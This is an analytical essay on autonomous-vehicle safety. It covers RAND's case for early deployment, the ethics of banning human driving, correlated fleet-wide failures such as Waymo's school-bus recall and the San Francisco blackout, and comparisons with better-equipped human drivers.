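| Automated death rate compared with the human average | Fewer deaths if everyone is replaced | Fewer deaths if only the most dangerous tenth is replaced |
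|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 20% | 42% |
| 50% lower | 50% | 45% |
| 90% lower | 90% | 49% |

In this example, a mediocre system does more good by replacing only the worst drivers than by replacing everyone, because most of the drivers are already safer than it is. Replacing everyone becomes much better than replacing only the worst drivers when the system is far safer than the average driver, but not before. Robotaxi companies can't select customers this precisely, but a ride home from a bar presumably does more for safety than one that replaces a sober commuter's drive.

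### RAND's case for releasing imperfect cars

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known attempt to model the transition. They compared allowing the sale of automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Over about 15 years, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over about 30 years, early release saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored, though in the least favourable cases the two policies saved about the same number. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

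RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

- **Release in 2020 at 10% safer.** The cars become about 90% safer than 2017's human drivers by 2035 and drive 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
- **Release in 2040 at about 90% safer.** People trust the cars sooner, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40. They save 580,000 lives by 2070.

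A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives saved each year is the deaths that would happen without automation, multiplied by the automated share of miles and by the reduction in the death rate. These yearly figures are then added up over 50 years. The table below assumes 36,640 deaths a year without automation and an automated share that grows evenly to 80%, over 40 years if the cars come out now and over 30 years if they come out later.

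| Invented policy | Lives saved over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer; cars reach 90% safer after 15 years | about 770,000 |
| Wait 20 years and release at 90% safer | about 400,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer; cars reach 90% safer after 5 years | about 790,000 |
| Wait 5 years and release at 90% safer | about 790,000 |
| Release now; a backlash takes the cars off the road from year 5 to year 30, then they return at 90% safer | about 180,000 |

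The totals in the top two rows are lower than RAND's, mostly because RAND's scenarios assume that travel grows, but the early policy saves nearly twice as many lives in both versions. Only about 7% of the 770,000 lives come from the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Most of the gain comes later, because early release puts many more automated cars on the road by the time they are very good.

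The result therefore depends on whether delaying deployment slows the cars' improvement. Kalra and Groves thought it would, because the software learns from miles driven, and they considered rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Waymo's team, however, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in the first 7.1 million rider-only miles, when its cars were a negligible part of US traffic. Reaching that level took years of testing, and the figure covers only injury crashes in a few cities, but it suggests that a company can make cars much more than 10% safer than human drivers without selling millions of mediocre ones.

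This weakens the argument for releasing barely safer cars and strengthens the argument against delaying Waymo. If a system has already made most of its safety gains, each year of delay allows preventable deaths and brings little further improvement. Once one good system exists, the case for releasing a competitor also depends on whose passengers it would take. RAND compared early self-driving cars with human drivers, but a robotaxi that is 10% safer than human drivers does harm if it takes passengers from one that is 80% safer.

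Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that their model doesn't predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, along with the growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars, the effect of automation on how much people travel, and whether older automated cars can be upgraded. The 500 scenarios show the results of many sets of guesses, so agreement among them is only as reliable as the range of guesses used.

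A 10% threshold would also be hard to verify. Detecting a 10% lower death rate would take roughly 70 billion miles of driving, so a regulator could easily approve a car that was slightly worse than human drivers. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Kalra herself didn't recommend releasing cars the moment they beat the average. She warned that a backlash against a crash could stop the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, as in the last row of the table. She thought the right answer was probably somewhere between barely better and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.)

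A staged release would avoid some of the drawbacks of both policies. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) describes a proposal from Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in crashes. Under it, cars that are two or four times safer than human drivers could run in supervised pilots, but full commercial deployment would require a higher standard. The companies could gain experience, and the public would get some of the benefit, before millions of people depended on the cars.

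### Later forecasts

Later forecasts are consistent with RAND's conclusion that wider use of safer cars prevents more harm, but they don't settle whether releasing them early is better than waiting. The most prominent is a research letter in *JAMA Surgery* led by Armaan Malhotra and Avery Nathens. Howe's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* describes them as a neurosurgery resident and a trauma surgeon in Toronto who often treat people hurt in crashes.

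Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* reports modelled estimates for the United States over a decade. If automated cars drove 1% of miles and halved the risk of injury, they would prevent more than 67,000 injuries. If they reached 10% of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%, they would prevent more than 1 million.

About 2.4 million people are injured on American roads each year. The hopeful scenario would prevent about a million injuries over a decade, or roughly 4% of the total, and the cautious one would prevent about 0.3%. Even the cautious scenario assumes the cars are 50% safer from the outset, so it can't be used to test RAND's claim about releasing cars that are only 10% safer.

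Self-driving cars would have to grow very fast to reach 10% of miles by 2035. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* cites a forecast of around 85,000 self-driving units in the US light-vehicle market by then. If each drove 60,000 miles a year, roughly what Waymo's cars drive now, they would cover about 0.15% of today's mileage. A fleet five times as large would still cover less than 1%.

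The same problem affects the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, advocates' estimate of the lives Washington loses by keeping driverless cars out. It assumes these cars would drive 10% of the city's miles, while acknowledging that they would reach that share gradually and that Washington's roads and drivers differ from those in Waymo's data. It's reasonable to estimate the harm caused by delay, but the first year's losses can't include benefits that a fleet would have taken many years to deliver.

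Human driving may also get safer in the meantime, leaving fewer deaths for full automation to prevent. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2023), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that existing driver-assistance features could prevent up to 250,000 deaths between 2021 and 2050. If the human death toll fell by a quarter, switching to systems with a tenth of today's death rate would save about 24,000 lives a year instead of 33,000.

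Road deaths fell from 43,230 in 2021 to 36,640 in 2025, although driverless cars covered almost none of the mileage. Some future reductions may be unrelated to driving. NHTSA is supporting programmes that let ambulance crews give patients blood before they reach hospital, and cites research showing this cuts deaths among trauma patients with severe bleeding by 37%.

### Does the record justify calling it a public health breakthrough?

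The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued for rapid expansion of self-driving cars in the *New York Times* on 2 December 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Car Crashes Are a Public Health Crisis. Autonomous Cars Are the Cure* (2025). He cited Waymo's record over nearly 100 million miles, in which its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Saving Lives, Doctor Calls It 'A Public Health Breakthrough'* quotes him as writing that if these results indicate the wider future, traffic deaths might no longer be a leading cause of death in the United States.

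Slotkin compared the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. He concluded that expanding automated driving quickly is a public health imperative.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier set this beside the opposite argument from a writer of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who finds it odd that companies keep testing on public roads after deaths and injuries. A drug trial with so many deaths would surely have stopped for an investigation, and a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial of a cancer treatment by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier called both arguments compelling.

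Several readers replied that drug trials do make that comparison. Patients die during cancer trials, and researchers check whether more die with the new treatment than without it. This answers the objection for total deaths, because a count of deaths involving automated cars is useful only if we know how many people would have died had humans driven the same miles.

But researchers don't wait for a comparison when a treatment plainly caused the harm. Another reader recalled a British trial in which about half a dozen healthy young men suffered organ failure soon after receiving a drug. The trial stopped immediately, because the cause was clear without a control group. A similar distinction applies to crashes. A death caused by a speeding driver hitting a Waymo stopped at a red light is like a cancer patient's death from cancer, while an injury to a woman dragged along the road by a Cruise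 car is like a drug's side effect. Investigators should examine the second kind of harm however good the cars' average safety record is.

Drug trials also have protections that robotaxis lack. Patients agree to take part, and researchers assign treatment at random and normally decide beforehand what results would stop the trial. Pedestrians in San Francisco never agreed to take part, and Waymo chose where to drive and supplies its own mileage figures. These differences don't show that Waymo's lower injury rate is wrong, but they support the objector's demand for outside investigators and stopping rules.

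The medical comparison also limits Slotkin's conclusion, because a successful trial supports only the drug tested and the outcomes measured. His "if" therefore matters a great deal. Clinicians on Doximity, a network for doctors, set a similar condition in an open letter, writing that the effect could rival that of seat belts if the results hold as deployment grows.

The clinicians also want continued investment in other ways to reduce road deaths and injuries, such as safer roads, speed enforcement, public transport and the prevention of impaired driving. Cities could lower speed limits this year, while a self-driving fleet large enough to halve national deaths is many years away. Still, Waymo's improvement on injuries in the cities where it operates is large enough to justify Slotkin's description, and it would be hard to defend keeping its cars out of similar cities until they are perfect.

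### Would it be wrong to keep driving?

If automated cars became much safer than people, governments would have to decide whether anyone should still drive. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that they should eventually ban it. The paper also forms part of a submission from Monash University (2018) to Australia's National Transport Commission. Its argument goes like this:

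1. While automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers, it is unethical to sell them.
2. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it.
3. Society accepts the danger from driving because people need to travel. It doesn't accept unnecessary danger, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular.
4. Once an automated car can make the same trip with less risk to other people, the extra risk from a human driver is unnecessary.
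5. A person who takes the wheel is then like a drunk robot, and the law should forbid it.

Sparrow and Howard expect courts and insurers to discourage human driving before legislators do. Someone hurt by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to switch off a safer automated system, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel. Insurance would cost more for people who insist on driving. Sparrow and Howard think the public would accept giving up driving more readily than speed limiters, because an automated car frees its owner from a chore, while a limiter only restricts the driver.

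Sparrow and Howard's comparison of human drivers to drunk drivers fits only if self-driving cars are much safer than humans. Crashes involving a drunk driver account for 30% of US road deaths. If drunk drivers covered, say, 4% of all miles, those miles would be about ten times as deadly as the rest. An average human would be that dangerous compared with a self-driving system that had a tenth of the human death rate. Compared with a system that was 10% safer, the human would be only 11% more dangerous. Sparrow and Howard would ban human driving as soon as machines are any safer, even if the difference were far too small for the comparison to fit.

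**Liberty.** Free societies let people impose small risks on each other. A lower speed limit would save lives, and Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that the law tolerates far more danger on the roads than it needs to. A defender of driving can therefore accept that humans are more dangerous and still deny that a small difference justifies a ban. If a minority of drivers cause most of the deaths, a narrower rule would also get much of the benefit, such as letting courts require people convicted of drunk driving to use automated cars. One of Schneier's readers adds that self-driving cars are easy to control centrally, so a ban would give governments, and presumably companies, power over where people can go. These concerns would outweigh a slight safety gain, though perhaps not a very large one.

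**Access.** A ban on human driving would be hardest on people whom automated cars serve badly. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that, for a while, buying and running an old used car may be cheaper than making the same trips by robotaxi. Somebody on a low income could lose their means of getting to work, and somebody in a snowy rural area might have no service at all. But automation would help people who can't drive now because of a disability. Sparrow and Howard are writing about cars that can handle cities and paved country roads. No company has yet shown that it can provide such cars everywhere. A ban would be much easier to justify once everyone had an affordable alternative.

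If one-tenth of driving causes half the deaths, for example, a system can be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. A careful person forced to ride in such a car would take on extra risk so that other people could be safer. Sparrow and Howard recognise that a Kantian, who holds that nobody should be used merely as a means to help others, might want to wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even the best. They reply that governments should weigh total harm when deciding public health policy, and that engineers will quickly close the gap between the average driver and the best one. They may be right about the engineers, but a government could wait until that gap has closed before forcing anyone to give up driving.

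The objection about consent also applies to automated cars, since pedestrians haven't agreed to face them any more than they have agreed to face human drivers. Even at a tenth of today's death rate, automated cars would kill thousands of people a year. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection to shifting risk from some people to others, which applies even if total deaths fall. Sparrow and Howard's own test is based on risk to third parties, so a system that protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians would fail it.

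Sparrow said in InDaily's *Designed to kill?* (2015) that he would support replacing the whole fleet if shown that it would reduce road deaths. An all-automated fleet might be safer than today's traffic even if the same cars did badly among human drivers, so a government could in theory save lives by banning human driving early. But he and Howard admit that it would be hard to know beforehand what such roads would be like. They expect milder laws, such as a requirement that new cars drive themselves and have no manual option. People could then keep their old cars until they wore out, and regulators would have years of evidence before the last human drivers had to stop.

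## Why judge a fleet of identical drivers against a whole fleet of people?

When a robotaxi company opens in a city, copies of one driver take over trips that thousands of different people would otherwise have driven, which is why the system is compared with the whole group of people it replaces. The comparison covers both the total harm each side does and whether crashes happen separately or many at once.

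### The argument, premise by premise

The fleet argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All the cars that run one software release have, in effect, the same driver, because any two of them would respond to the same situation in nearly the same way.
2. That driver replaces a population, which includes careful, careless and drunk people in the proportions in which they drive.
3. Whether the system is good for the public depends on whether it does less harm than those people would have done over the same miles.
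4. Regulators should therefore compare the system's record with the whole population's record, and not with that of any single driver.

This version is a reconstruction. Different people have argued for different parts of it.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's behaviour near school buses after news reports about one car. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency relied on the idea that the cars share a driver. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. One person's mistake would give little reason to conclude that other people had done the same.

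A reader's comment under Alyssa Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) comes closest to making the whole argument. The reader accepts that the median driver is much better than the mean one, but argues that if robots replace everybody, they only have to beat the mean. The reader adds that replacement happens gradually, starting with taxi drivers, who are probably sober, though cheaper rides may also take some drunk or tired drivers off the road.

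Vance applies similar reasoning to AI in general. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, and perhaps once a year an employee makes the news for shouting racial slurs at a customer. If one in ten such incidents gets a news story, there are ten a year among roughly 25 billion customers. A language model that served all those customers would have to offend no more than one in 2.5 billion to match the workforce. The model should be compared with the whole workforce, rather than with a single polite cashier, because it would be doing every employee's job.

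The premises are only roughly true of today's robotaxis. It is hard to know which driver a robotaxi replaces, since its passenger might otherwise have taken a bus. Two cars in the same situation may also behave differently, because a fleet can run several software versions at once and remote workers help the cars with some decisions. But the argument only requires the cars to be much more alike than human drivers are, and they plainly are.

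### What a population of drivers does badly and well

Including every driver in the benchmark usually favours the machine, because the worst drivers cause so much of the harm. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, observes that a system with the average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". A fleet with that rate would leave total crashes unchanged if it replaced drunk and sober drivers alike, even though the rate sounds like a poor standard for one car.

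A population of human drivers has strengths that no single driver has. Suppose a badly placed sign confuses one driver in fifty. The other 49 steer around the one who stops, and somebody may get out and wave the traffic through. If a self-driving program can't handle the same sign, every car that runs it may stop there. People also improvise in different ways, so other drivers usually don't repeat one person's bad idea.

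Roads also accommodate human mistakes. One of Vance's readers points out that everyday tasks have developed around the errors people tend to make, so replacing a person with a machine that makes different errors can cause trouble even if it makes fewer. Road designers have spent a century adapting streets to human errors, for example by putting barriers on sharp bends to protect sleepy drivers, but they haven't done the same for software errors such as misjudging a school bus.

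### Vance's estimate, four years on

Vance's essay also estimated how reliable human drivers are. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles. Vance assumed a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal decision in 10 billion. A very good text-generation system of the time failed about three times in 100,000, so people seemed about five orders of magnitude more reliable. Vance used this gap to explain why driverless cars had taken so long while other uses of AI had advanced quickly.

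The assumption of 100 decisions a mile is arbitrary. For the same driving, the human failure rate would be one in 100 million with one decision a mile and one in 100 billion with 1,000. Vance called the numbers rough and expected people to do far better in any version of the calculation.

Dividing the death rate by a number of decisions doesn't measure how often a person decides badly, because most bad decisions on the road aren't fatal. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back a second later. Other drivers make room, and airbags and barriers protect people when nobody corrects the mistake in time. The death rate reflects these corrections and protections as well as the original decisions, so the result isn't comparable with the error rate of a system that gets one attempt at each answer.

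The same method applied to Waymo now gives a very different result from the one in 2022. At 100 decisions a mile, Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles contain about 27 billion decisions. No Waymo is known to have started a fatal crash, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at about one fatal decision in 9 billion, which is close to Vance's figure for people.

The estimate also assumes that each decision fails or succeeds independently of the others. This is a reasonable simplification for millions of different people, but it can be badly wrong for thousands of cars that run the same program.

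### Equal averages and unequal risks

Consider two hypothetical fleets of 10,000 cars. In the independent fleet, each car has a 1% chance of crashing in any year, whatever happens to the others. In the shared-fault fleet, cars never crash individually, but each year there is a 1% chance that a software fault makes all 10,000 crash. Both fleets average 100 crashes a year (1% of 10,000).

| | Independent fleet | Shared-fault fleet |
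|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per year | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes in an ordinary year | about 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Crashes in a very bad year | about 130 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |
| Chance of ten years without a crash | practically none | 90% |

Each passenger faces the same risk in both fleets. The difference lies in how strongly the crashes are correlated. If n cars each have probability p of crashing, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then

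variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10 when ρ = 0 and about 995 when ρ = 1. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 100, ten times its value for independent cars. In a large fleet, a connection between cars that is too weak to notice in any pair can therefore account for most of the risk.

The shared-fault fleet is much harder to assess from its record, which would probably look perfect after ten years. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of the fault was below 1%, the fleet would need about 300 years without the fault occurring. Adding more cars would not shorten that by much, because a million cars that receive the same update on the same day test it only against that day's conditions. This is a serious problem with relying on an average crash rate, which means assuming that more miles always provide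 more evidence.

Ten thousand crashes in one day would do more damage than the same number spread over a century. Hospitals could not treat everybody, so some people would die of injuries they would have survived on a normal day.

A company can limit the damage if it sees the fault in time. If the 10,000 crashes would be spread evenly over a year and the company stops the fleet after a day, about 27 cars would crash. Releasing an update to 1% of the fleet first would also limit the damage. Neither precaution works against a fault that stays hidden until a citywide emergency sets it off in every car at once.

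Avoiding rare disasters can mean accepting more crashes on average. If the yearly chance of the shared fault were 0.1% instead of 1%, the fleet of identical drivers would average 10 crashes a year, a tenth of the independent fleet's total. Choosing the independent fleet would then mean accepting 90 more crashes a year on average to avoid a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe. Many people might make that choice for nuclear power stations, but it's less obvious for cars, which already kill about 100 Americans every day.

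Human drivers aren't fully independent either, because ice, fog and New Year's Eve raise the risk for many of them at once. But people slow down by different amounts and take different routes, and no overnight update can change how all of them drive.

Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that failures shared across a fleet could make predictions based on early crash data wrong. Their examples included a defective update, overloaded mobile networks and a large power cut that disabled traffic signals. Missy Cummings's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes an earlier case in which 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote centre and trapped another driver in the resulting jam. Two larger cases have since tested the warning.

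### The school buses

Every US state forbids drivers from passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began repeatedly passing such buses.

Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

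- **Mid-September:** Waymo deployed the release across most of the fleet.
- **22 September:** in the first known case, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it.
- **October:** engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such events.
- **5–17 November:** Waymo sent corrected software to every affected car.
- **10 December:** it filed a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles.

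Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. This was a mild common-cause failure. A change presumably meant to improve the cars' driving caused thousands of them to make the same error within weeks.

The violations continued after the correction. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the Austin school district had recorded 24 by mid-January, including three in December after the update had reached the whole fleet. The district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and two or three more violations followed.

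On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of the period.

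### What human drivers did around the same buses

In the best-documented incident, the human drivers look worse than the robotaxi. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January 2026. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth passenger vehicle passed, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove on, followed by the vehicle behind it.

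Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. The Waymo's software had handled the situation better than those drivers until a person gave it the wrong answer. (This was also a different failure from the one behind the recall, which helps to explain why one software fix was not enough.)

American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). In Austin, the school district issued more than 7,000 violations during the months in which Waymo received 24, or about one in 300. But Waymo had just over 100 cars among the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, according to a commentary in School Transportation News. On those figures, there was one violation for every four Waymos and one for every 263 other vehicles, so Waymo's rate per vehicle was about 65 times as high.

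The ratio exaggerates the difference. A Waymo drives about 60,000 miles a year, perhaps five times as far as an ordinary car, and adjusting for mileage alone reduces the ratio from 65 to about 13. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles also rarely go near the buses of the one district whose cameras recorded the violations. Waymo's cars may well have been worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses in late 2025, but a fair comparison requires the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its fix made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Given the violations that followed, that claim is hard to accept without those counts.

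Austin's police also compared how people and Waymo learn. About 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept reoffending. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 7,000 violations spread over 2.1 million vehicles give a typical vehicle about a 0.3% chance of getting one. Hardly anyone would be cited twice even if people learned nothing from fines, while Waymo's citations all go to a single owner with many cars. The district's yearly total is better evidence that people learn. It fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 violations to a little over 7,000 after buses got cameras in 2024, though the counting method may also have changed.

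The expected number of deaths from 24 illegal passes of school buses is tiny. According to NHTSA, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the ten years to 2023. At 42 million violations a year, that is about one death for every 12 million violations. The case for the recall is instead that the behaviour was illegal, it endangered children in particular, Waymo could correct it at little cost, and the number of violations would have grown with the fleet.

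This is why Changing Lanes supports a rule from Families for Safe Streets under which regulators would respond to persistent unlawful behaviour even when nobody crashes. They would first review a fleet, then suspend it, and finally withdraw its permission to operate. Regulators would only need to count observable events, so they could apply the rule long before there are enough deaths to compare. They should still adjust for mileage, since a hundred cars will break more rules than one.

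### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and Waymos stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm it was safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says the blackout caused a surge of these requests and then a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

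Many small delays can add up to one large failure when cars queue for help from remote workers. Suppose 70 workers can each answer one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 90 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are stuck, and the last of them will wait more than eight minutes. Although each car is behaving cautiously, together they block the city. The request rates here are invented, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports an actual staff of 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

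City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026:

- There were nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. Other accounts give this as the number of cars, but one car could have stopped several times.
- People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's count is 62, with firefighters or other first responders moving two more.
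- At least three cars hindered emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, one ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymos blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.
- A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

A crash rate would leave out nearly all of this. Waymo says its cars got through the 7,000 dark signals without incident, so the evening may have slightly improved its crash record. If someone waiting for that ambulance had died, the death would not have appeared in any comparison of crashes per mile.

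Nobody appears to have systematically counted what human drivers did that night. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead signals, and police had to direct traffic by hand, so people were clearly struggling too. Some drivers probably went through dark junctions without stopping. But they didn't have to wait for an answer from a shared office before moving. Fortune (2025) describes other cars swerving around Waymos that had stopped in the middle of junctions. Human taxi drivers would very likely have had more near misses at the signals and caused far less obstruction, though the evidence for this is mostly video and common sense.

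*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis, reports that Koopman and Cummings both called for extra permits once a fleet grows past a certain size. The San Francisco power cut supports their proposal. Having cars ask for confirmation was sensible for a small fleet but became dangerous as the fleet grew, even though no individual car drove any worse. A permit for 100 cars therefore shouldn't automatically cover 3,000. Koopman noted that an earthquake would have been a harder test.

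Waymo has since changed its software, trained hotline staff and improved its plans for extra staffing. But at the hearing it would not say how many people it had added, and it didn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" warnings into its cars. A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### One correction for every car

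Because the drivers in a fleet are identical, a fix can spread to all of them, just as a fault can. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates Waymo's operational changes to the same day, so one car's experience changed the instructions for the whole fleet within hours. When a person drives into a flood, other drivers can learn from it only if they hear about it.

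After the power cut, Waymo also sent every car an update that gave it information about regional outages. Teaching millions of people to handle dark signals better would take years of campaigning, and many would still get it wrong.

The value of fleet-wide updates depends on how quickly the company notices a fault and whether its correction works. With the school buses, Waymo updated the fleet in 12 days, but 56 days passed between the first known case and the last car's update. Violations then continued for months. Fast distribution is an advantage, but a smaller one than "fix it once, fix it everywhere" suggests. New faults also keep appearing as fleets enter new settings. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

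In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that because the same program drives the whole fleet, the law should judge it by the fleet's aggregate performance. This would count both the crashes a design causes and those it prevents. For example, a program that brakes earlier for pedestrians may cause a few more rear-end collisions but prevent many worse ones. A court that looked only at one rear-end collision might condemn that design. Judging the whole fleet could also spare courts from re-examining the same software after every crash.

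A fleet with a good overall safety record can still have a fault that engineers could easily remove. Waymo's injury record was far better than that of human drivers throughout the period when its cars were passing stopped school buses, which they shouldn't have been doing. Koopman and Widen describe an extreme hypothetical case in which automated cars halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject avoidable patterns of harm like this even when total harm falls.

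A court could make better use of Geistfeld's idea by comparing the fleet with itself, asking whether the same cars would have done less harm overall with one feature changed. The answer is easy for the school buses, because waiting until the lights stop flashing delays a car by a few seconds. A robotaxi's speed past a school would be much harder to judge this way, because the company would hold most of the data.

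### A human fleet with better equipment

The comparison so far is with people as they drive now. People could drive much more safely with equipment that already exists:

- An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.
- A speed limiter keeps the car to the local limit.
- Attention monitoring uses a camera to detect when a driver looks away or falls asleep.
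- Automatic emergency braking stops the car, or slows it, when a collision is close.

Goodall's figures give a rough idea of how much better the same people could drive. They come from a study that recorded more than 3,500 volunteers over about 30 million miles. Goodall calculated that people were sober, rested, attentive and cautious for 18.7% of their driving, and that this "model" driving produced 12.3% of the crashes. Its crash rate was 13.5 per million miles, compared with 20.2 for all driving, so crashes would fall by about a third if everyone always drove that way.

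| Driving included | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober only | 20.1 |
| Cautious only | 14.8 |
| Attentive only | 13.5 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 13.5 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from attention and almost none from sobriety, because the study counted even low-speed bumps that did no damage, and drunk driving is a small share of all driving. Sobriety matters far more for deaths. Drunk-driving and speeding crashes accounted for between 30% and 59% of deaths in 2024, depending on how much the two overlap, so perfect interlocks and speed limiters could prevent at most that share. Attention monitoring would do more to prevent ordinary collisions.

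(The last row is intriguing, because people with a child in the back crashed only a third as often as the average. They may also have been driving at safer times and on slower roads, so the child can't take all the credit.)

An improved human fleet is a much harder opponent for a mediocre system but barely affects the result for a very good one:

| System's injury-crash rate | Against people today | Against people with a third fewer crashes | Against people with half as many crashes |
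|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better system | 20% lower | 20% higher | 60% higher |
| Moderately better system | 40% lower | 10% lower | 20% higher |
| Waymo's current record | 82% lower | 73% lower | 64% lower |

No government requires all this equipment in every car, although the European Union requires weaker versions of some of it in new ones. The improved fleet is therefore a poor standard for deciding whether to allow a self-driving system. If a regulator rejects a system that is 20% safer than today's drivers because better-equipped drivers would be safer than the system, today's drivers will drive those miles instead, at today's crash rate. Rejecting the system helps only if it makes the better equipment more likely, and there is little reason to expect that.

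The improved fleet is a fair comparison when a government is deciding where to spend money and political effort. Suppose officials could either subsidise robotaxis or pay for alcohol interlocks in the cars of people convicted of drunk driving. Comparing robotaxis only with today's drivers would credit automation with safety gains that a much cheaper device could deliver. Some would reply that voters could have demanded such devices but didn't, so society accepts the present death toll. Goodall partly concedes this but points out that drunk driving and speeding are still illegal and that police enforce those laws. People can reject a device in their own car without approving of all the behaviour it would have prevented.

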